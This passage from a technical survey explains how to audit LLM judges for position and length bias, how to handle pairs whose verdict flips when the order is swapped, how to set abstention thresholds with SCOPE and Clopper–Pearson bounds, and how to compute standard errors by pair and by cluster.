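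They also averaged the verdicts from matched swaps and estimated sensitivity from the averages. For Llama-4-Scout, averaging recovered only 54% of the sensitivity estimated with the position term, and for gemma-3n-E4B it recovered 71%. The median across the 15 judges was 93%, so averaging works well for most judges but badly for the few with a strong bias.

Adjusting for position changed which judges looked worst. Liu and colleagues listed the three least sensitive judges in each dataset with and without this adjustment. One of the three changed on In-House, one on UltraFeedback (a large set of preference data), two on MT-Bench, and none on Chatbot Arena. A developer who dropped the bottom three would therefore have dropped different judges on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th of 20 judges to 15th. On MT-Bench, the adjustment changed the winner among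 the six competing models from claude-v1 to GPT-4. Human votes also rank GPT-4 above claude-v1.

These ranking changes come from comparing two analyses of the verdicts as recorded, without averaging each pair's verdicts over both orders. They show what can happen when an analysis ignores position, but the changes might be smaller in an audit that ran every pair in both orders. Predictions of human votes also improved only slightly, with log loss (a measure of prediction error) on MT-Bench falling from 0.569 to 0.560.

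The correction does not work for every biased judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on matched swaps. In the test on In-House, its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the position term, and so was Mixtral's. Such a judge might respond to quality if position did not decide nearly every verdict, but its verdicts contain almost no evidence either way. The distinction hardly matters to a user choosing a judge today, because the verdicts are useless in both cases.

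### Averaging odds and adding human votes

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, also give each judge its own position term, and they explain why averaging probabilities misstates a judge's preference. In the example above, the odds for A were 13.5 to 1 in one order and 1 to 6 in the other. Averaging the log-odds is equivalent to taking the square root of 13.5 × 1/6, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% for A. This is the judge's preference without position bias. Averaging the two probabilities gives 53.7%.

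The two averages always give the same winner, but with different confidence. In the earlier February example, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.40 for "29", averaging probabilities gives 65% and averaging log-odds gives 71%. The higher figure is correct only if the slot shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both orders. Log-odds also become extreme when a probability is close to 0 or 1, so one overconfident reply can dominate the log-odds average.

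A statistical model with a position term doesn't need every pair in both orders to estimate position bias. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, the judge gives a fixed bonus to the first slot, and the tests always show A before B, B before C and A before C. A appears to beat B, and B to beat C, by one bonus each. If these gaps reflected quality, A would beat C by two bonuses, but it beats C by only one, and this mismatch reveals the bias. Cai and colleagues prove that the position effect can be estimated whenever the comparisons link all the models and contain at least one loop with such a mismatch, the shortest being a pair shown in both orders.

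A common test design fails this condition: a developer compares several new models with several old ones and always puts the new model's answer first. A first-slot bonus then looks exactly like better quality in the new models, and more comparisons of the same kind will not separate the two. Swapping even a few pairs would let the developer estimate the bonus, but the estimate would assume that the bias is the same on the unswapped pairs. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the bias varies by task, which makes that assumption doubtful, so running every pair in both orders is safer.

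Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders, using three sets of human preferences, Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. They then took the five judges that were most useful for testing order sensitivity and kept all but 5% of the comparisons in one order. A model that pooled the judges without position terms became much worse at predicting human votes. Adding eight artificial judges that chose only by position made it even worse. Predictions from the models with position terms stayed stable.

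A judge without position bias can still disagree with people, so the method also uses a small number of human comparisons. It treats the judges' shared ranking as a guide and uses the human votes mainly to decide how strongly to follow it. Ranking 20 models from human votes alone requires estimating 19 score differences. If people's preferences follow the judges' shared ranking, only one number has to be estimated, and the expected excess error from a large sample of votes is about 19 times smaller. If people and judges differ, relying on that ranking adds an error that more votes cannot remove. The method therefore chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each weight would predict human votes left out of the fit.

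### Biases that the comparisons cannot reveal

Position is easier to correct than other biases because an auditor can change an answer's slot without changing the answer. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot separate a preference for features such as length from a preference for quality. Let θ be an answer's quality, x its length and c the strength of the judge's preference for length. The judge's verdict on answers a and b depends on

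θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b).

Adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted verdict the same, because the two changes cancel. A judge that overvalues long answers would therefore produce the same data as a judge that correctly recognizes long answers as better.

More data does not reduce the problem. Xu and colleagues fixed c at different values, refitted everything else and measured how much worse the model fitted the verdicts. The fit did not change in any of their 48 sets of real verdicts, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software that reports a "debiased" score from such data gets it from built-in assumptions, typically that length and quality are unrelated.

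That assumption helped in some tests and hurt in others. In a set of answers built so that length was unrelated to quality, correcting for wordiness added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the five best answers that five inexpensive judges found. Taking a majority vote over swapped orders left these judges' average unchanged at 61%. In SummEval, a set of summaries rated by people, longer summaries tended to be better, and the same correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

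*OSCAR* can include a length term without contradicting the proof because the two papers score different things. Xu and colleagues give every answer its own quality score, while Liu and colleagues give one score to each competing model. A model's answers vary in length from question to question, so Liu and colleagues can estimate a length effect, but the estimate still mixes bias with quality if a model's longer answers are also its better ones.

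A judge's preference for its own family of models can be just as hard to isolate. Liu and colleagues describe two families, each with one competing model and one judge. If both judges choose each model half the time, the models may be equally good and the judges fair. Or the first model may be better, but its own family's judge undervalues it and the other judge favors the rival. The verdicts are the same in both cases, but a judge from a third family could help to tell them apart, provided it isn't biased toward either family.

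Xu and colleagues found two ways to obtain the missing information about length. One is to have the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any steady preference reflects length. With 40 pieces of content in two versions each, the verdicts gave strong evidence about c, whereas the ordinary design had given none.

The other way is to collect trusted labels for a few pairs and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in tests on 60 sets of answers, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. But with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where the judge's preference for length was misleading.

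An audit with known answers already has the labels needed to check whether a judge prefers longer descriptions. Mule and colleagues split their test by whether the better idea had the longer description, as it did in about half the pairs. The version of Qwen fine-tuned on labels had a strict accuracy of 78.5% when the better idea had the longer description and 75.8% when it had the shorter one, a gap that could easily be chance. For the version trained by reinforcement learning, the figures were 78.7% and 66.3%. That model had the highest accuracy on agreed pairs in the study, and neither that score nor its agreement rate showed its preference for longer descriptions.

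## Handling abstentions and stating uncertainty

Judge Y, from the earlier comparison, flips on 400 of its 1,000 pairs. The auditor can send those pairs to a better judge, run more calls on them, record them as ties or drop them. The choice affects the audit's cost and result.

### Four ways to treat an unsettled pair

Sending flipped pairs to a person or a stronger model usually costs the most per pair. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, replacing coin tosses with 400 reviews raises Y's accuracy from 74% to 86%. The same change raises judge X's accuracy only from 72.5% to 74%, because X flips on just 50 pairs and its 250 stable errors are never reviewed. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) raises the same concern about medical grading, where a wrong but definite label doesn't prompt an automatic system to refer the case to a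 physician.

When a comparison is escalated, a human reviewer should see the answers in random order and without the judge's verdicts, while a stronger model should judge the pair in both orders. Escalation can also mix two standards in one ranking. If the judge favors long answers and the reviewer does not, longer answers have an advantage in clear comparisons but not in close ones.

More calls may cost less than a reviewer, though one more round in both orders takes 800 calls for Y. The voting examples showed that extra calls help only if the judge's verdicts vary between calls and its slight preferences tend to be right.

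Recording a flipped pair as a tie takes no extra work and keeps every pair in the analysis. It pulls win rates toward 50%, which does little harm to a ranking if the flipped pairs are in fact close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, with human ratings as the reference. The judges flipped mostly on texts with similar ratings. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was much more consistent on the quarter of pairs with the widest rating gaps (46%) than on the closest quarter (9%), and wide-gap pairs affect a ranking most. Brocai and Becker caution that close pairs matter more when the competitors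 are leading models of similar quality.

Ties that the judge itself declares can likewise be left out or counted as half wins. Cai and colleagues reached the same qualitative conclusions either way, though they had already excluded one judge that declared ties more than half the time on every dataset.

Dropping the flipped pairs also takes no extra work, but it changes the mix of comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' study of research proposals, GPT-5.2 was compared 200 times with each of three other models. After the flipped pairs are dropped, comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three, fall from 33% of GPT-5.2's total to 27%, while those with the weakest rise to 39%. GPT-5.2 wins 90% of the remaining comparisons, compared with 81% if each flipped pair is kept and counted as half a win. A Bradley–Terry model accounts for the changed mix of opponents but still exaggerates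 the gaps between models, because dropping flipped pairs makes close contests look more one-sided.

Dropping flipped pairs from training data lowers the error rate of Y's labels from 26% to 10%. But it also removes close pairs, which could teach a model finer distinctions, and keeps the errors the judge makes in both orders. Labeling flipped pairs by coin toss adds noise that partly cancels out over many examples, whereas a consistent preference for long answers biases every affected label the same way. If length alone decides 100 of 1,000 labels and the judge flips on 300 other pairs, dropping the flips raises the share decided by length from 10% to 14%. A developer could instead keep each flipped pair and use the judge's probability, averaged over both orders, as the label, so that a pair at 52% barely pushes the model toward either answer.

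### Choosing a confidence threshold

In selective judging, the user accepts only verdicts whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of abstention in scientific reasoning, uses the two standard measures, coverage (the share of cases accepted) and selective risk (the error rate among accepted cases). Here are invented figures for a judge that reports a confidence with each of 1,000 verdicts.

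| Minimum confidence | Accepted | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 260 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 144 | 80% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 12 | 30% | 4% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it summarizes the judge's performance in one number, and lower is better. This area includes coverage levels a user may never need, so the study also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

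The method works only if confidence is higher on correct verdicts than on incorrect ones, and a plausible abstention rate does not show that it is. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to hand over problems they could not solve. One version kept 82.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But its choice to keep or hand over was right on only 79.0% of problems, lower than the 81.8% it would have achieved by keeping them all.

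The plain agreement rule, which accepts a verdict if it is the same in both orders, gives only one combination of coverage and error rate. For judge Y, this is 60% coverage with a 10% error rate. A user who needs 5% errors or 80% coverage cannot adjust the rule to get either. The rule also does not limit the error rate, since *Will the Judge Flip?* found many wrong verdicts that stayed the same in both orders.

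### How SCOPE sets its threshold

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn the two orders into a graded uncertainty score and then choose a threshold for a target error rate. They start from the averaged probability described earlier. If p is the average probability of answer A over the two orders, the uncertainty is the entropy

s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The score peaks at 0.69 when p is 50% and falls toward zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. A judge that is 95% sure of the same answer in both orders gets 0.20, while one that is 95% sure of the same slot gets 0.69. The February example, which averages 65%, gets the same score as a judge that gives 65% in both orders, so the score does not distinguish position bias from a close call.

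When a verdict flips between orders, the winning answer's probability is below 50% in one of them, so its average over the two orders is below 75%. A threshold that requires an average above 75% therefore accepts only verdicts that agree in both orders, and leaves out the less confident of those. A lower threshold can accept some flips.

To set the threshold, the user needs a calibration set, a sample of pairs with known answers. SCOPE accepts as many of the least uncertain verdicts as it can while keeping

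(errors + 1) / accepted verdicts ≤ α,

where α is the target error rate. With α = 10%, a set of 500 accepted verdicts may contain at most 49 errors. The added error allows for the next, unseen pair.

Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 pairs per benchmark, using half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. Each cell shows coverage followed by the error rate among accepted verdicts, for a target of 10%.

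| Judge | MT-bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6%, 9.7% | 59.4%, 9.9% | 43.0%, 9.9% | 2.3%, 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4%, 9.8% | 89.2%, 9.9% | 46.6%, 9.7% | 11.4%, 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2%, 9.9% | 98.3%, 9.8% | 55.1%, 9.9% | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3%, 9.8% | 93.5%, 9.9% | 58.3%, 9.9% | not reported |

Without abstention, these judges were wrong on 22–27% of the MT-bench pairs. On JudgeBench, where the two Qwen models were right only about 60% of the time, meeting the target required abstaining on nearly every pair. All four judges are old and gave verdicts without written reasoning, so newer judges may have very different coverage (the share of pairs they judge rather than abstain on).

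The graded score was better than plain agreement at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In all 12 tests on the first three benchmarks, a randomly chosen correct verdict was 1.6 to 10.5 points more likely to have higher confidence than a randomly chosen error when confidence came from the graded score. Agreement among five repeated calls was a much worse signal, and was no better than chance in five of six tests.

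Majority voting over those five calls seemed to raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MT-bench from 73% for a single call to 84%. Voting alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because repeated samples of a choice between A and B should mostly return the option the model already prefers. The prompt, the reasoning or the placement of the answers probably differed too.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes an earlier selective method, which passes doubtful pairs from one judge model to another. In Badshah and colleagues' comparison on MT-bench, it accepted 17–23% of pairs, while SCOPE accepted 25–54%. The comparison lists each judge separately, so it does not show what escalation would add. The older method also aims for a stricter guarantee, which lowers its coverage.

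#### The guarantee and its limits

SCOPE's stated guarantee is that the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α on average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate at any one threshold can be higher. With a judge trained specifically for comparisons, the error rate on MT-bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits, so many splits exceeded 10%.

The proof also has a gap because it treats a new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs, although the method fits the threshold to the calibration pairs alone. Suppose a judge is wrong on 11% of pairs and its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors. Every threshold then gives an 11% error rate, so a method that guarantees an error rate of at most 10% should accept nothing. But SCOPE will accept some verdicts if, for example, the ten least uncertain calibration verdicts are all right, which has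 a 31% chance of happening. The measured error rates suggest that the problem is small when uncertainty tracks errors well and the calibration set is large, but they don't prove that the method always works.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which in practice means that new pairs come from the same source as the calibration pairs. When Badshah and colleagues set the threshold on RewardBench and applied it to the harder MT-bench, the error rate rose to 16–19%. When they set it on MT-bench and applied it to RewardBench, the error rate stayed at 4–5%, but the threshold excluded more verdicts than necessary.

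Calibration labels have to be accurate too. When the researchers reversed 10% of them at random, Qwen2.5-14B's coverage on MT-bench fell from 51% to 14%, because some correct verdicts looked wrong. Random label errors made the method too cautious, but labels that share the judge's mistakes, such as a preference for long answers, could make it accept too many verdicts. The number of labels mattered less, since 200 gave nearly the same coverage as 1,000.

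### Sending uncertain cases to a second mode

In August 2026 the same team published *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), which gives the judge a second attempt at uncertain cases before it abstains. The judge marks single answers to factual questions true or false, so there is no order to swap. It first relies on its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the uncertainty of the new verdict is above a second threshold, the system abstains and flags the case for human review.

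The system chooses the thresholds by trying many combinations on labeled data. For each one, it calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the error rate that falls below the true rate for at most 5% of calibration sets. Among the combinations whose bound is at most α, it picks the one that accepts the most verdicts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers, with α = 20%.

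| Questions | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Error rate with search | Coverage with search, stricter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |

Search results explain only part of the gain. In one control, the researchers used the second prompt but left the space for search results empty. Coverage on HotpotQA still rose from 5% to 57%, so the new wording accounted for most of the increase and the search results for the other 17 points. According to the paper's text, coverage without search results was no more than 7%, which contradicts its table.

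The last column shows coverage under a full guarantee. The bound is valid for thresholds fixed in advance, but the system picks the best of many threshold combinations, some of which may look good by luck. The stricter version in the last column corrects for every combination tried. This correction is overly cautious because neighboring thresholds accept almost the same cases, so a valid method could reach coverage somewhere between the two columns.

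The guarantee also assumes the cases are independent draws from one source and that search quality stays stable. When the researchers repeated the searches for two of the question sets about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the old thresholds still kept errors below the target.

A Clopper–Pearson bound also works for the plain agreement rule, and is simpler to apply there because there is no threshold to choose. If judge Y's 600 stable verdicts on a labeled sample include 60 errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 12%. This bound gives the rule a guarantee for similar pairs, but the user still cannot choose a different error rate.

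### Counting pairs, not calls

Error rates and accuracies from a sample need a standard error, which measures how much they would vary from one sample of pairs to another. As before, the unit is the pair, not the call. For order-averaged accuracy, a pair scores 1 if the judge is right in both orders, ½ if it flips and 0 if it is wrong in both. If a is the order-averaged accuracy, φ the flip rate and n the number of pairs, then

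standard error = √{[a(1 − a) − φ/4] / n}.

Treating the 2n calls as independent gives √[a(1 − a)/(2n)] instead.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Order-averaged accuracy | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Flip rate | 5% | 40% |
| Standard error by pair | 1.37 points | 0.96 points |
| Standard error if calls were independent | 1.00 points | 0.98 points |

The shortcut understates X's uncertainty by more than a quarter but is almost right for Y. The two formulas agree when φ = 2a(1 − a), which is how often a judge would flip if its errors in the two orders were independent. That rate is 38% for Y, close to its actual 40%, but 40% for X, far above its actual 5%. X's second call mostly repeats the first and adds little information, so the shortcut understates uncertainty most for consistent judges.

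Pairs can depend on each other too, for example when several share a question. The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The auditor draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs for each question drawn, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters this way. Li, Miao and colleagues did the same with pairs from a common source when they measured the gain from averaging the two orders.

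Wang and colleagues compared resampling whole sets of papers with resampling single pairs. Each of their 200 sets produced six pairs. Resampling whole sets made the intervals 11–27% wider, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many more items a comparison needs because of clustering:

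design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters.

On MMLU-Pro, with about 859 questions per subject, the median correlation between questions in the same subject was 0.001 across nine comparisons between models, which was enough to nearly double the number of questions needed. In one comparison, where the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects, the number needed was 31.5 times as large (a design effect of 31.5).

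Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

Accuracy on agreed pairs is computed from fewer pairs than the other scores. In the research forecasts, GPT-5 has 773 agreed pairs and a standard error of about 1.7 points, while untrained Qwen3-8B has 253 agreed pairs and a standard error of about 2.9 points. An auditor who wants 700 agreed pairs from a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders 29% of the time has to start with about 2,400 pairs. The number of agreed pairs also varies from sample to sample, so a bootstrap should recount them in each resample.

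### Testing two judges on the same pairs

When two judges see the same pairs, the auditor should subtract their scores pair by pair and calculate the standard error of the differences. This removes the variation that comes from pairs being easy or hard for both judges. Y leads X by 1.5 points on order-averaged accuracy. Treating the judges' samples as separate gives a standard error of 1.67 points. In the earlier example, where all of X's flips fall among Y's, the paired standard error is 0.93 points if both judges make the same errors on the 600 pairs they both settle, and 1.44 points if they have no errors in common. Y's lead is less than two standard errors in every case, so it could be due to chance.

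For a yes-or-no score such as strict accuracy, McNemar's test compares two judges using only the pairs they score differently. If the judges are equally good, each of these pairs is as likely to favor one as the other. Brocai and Becker used this test to compare how often judges flipped, and a paired bootstrap to compare their rankings.

Comparing many judges also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six judges make 15 pairwise comparisons. If all six were equally good and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false difference at the usual 5% level. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first failure. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired and clustered analysis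 to any number of models. With six models and 1,497 shared questions, Mandujano Reyes found that claims about which model was better needed both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

### What to report

An average same-order flip rate can hide a small group of very unstable questions. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, one judge's flip rate over ten runs in one order was 6.2% overall, but 35% on the questions where its verdict changed at least once. The study also reports excluding one of the 80 questions, which never produced a readable verdict in that order.

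The table is a sample report for judge X. The split of the flips and the details of the repeats are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,000, each from a different question |
| Right in both orders | 700 |
| Wrong in both orders | 250 |
| First slot both times | 30 |
| Second slot both times | 20 |
| Unreadable outputs | 0 of 2,000 calls |
| Tie rule | Judge must pick one answer; each flip scores half |
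| Same-order flip rate | 3% of 200 repeated pairs (95% interval 1.1–6.4%) |
| Order-averaged accuracy | 72.5% (95% interval 69.8–75.2%) |
| Strict accuracy | 70.0% (95% interval 67.2–72.8%) |
| Accuracy on agreed pairs | 73.7% of 950 pairs (95% interval 70.9–76.5%) |
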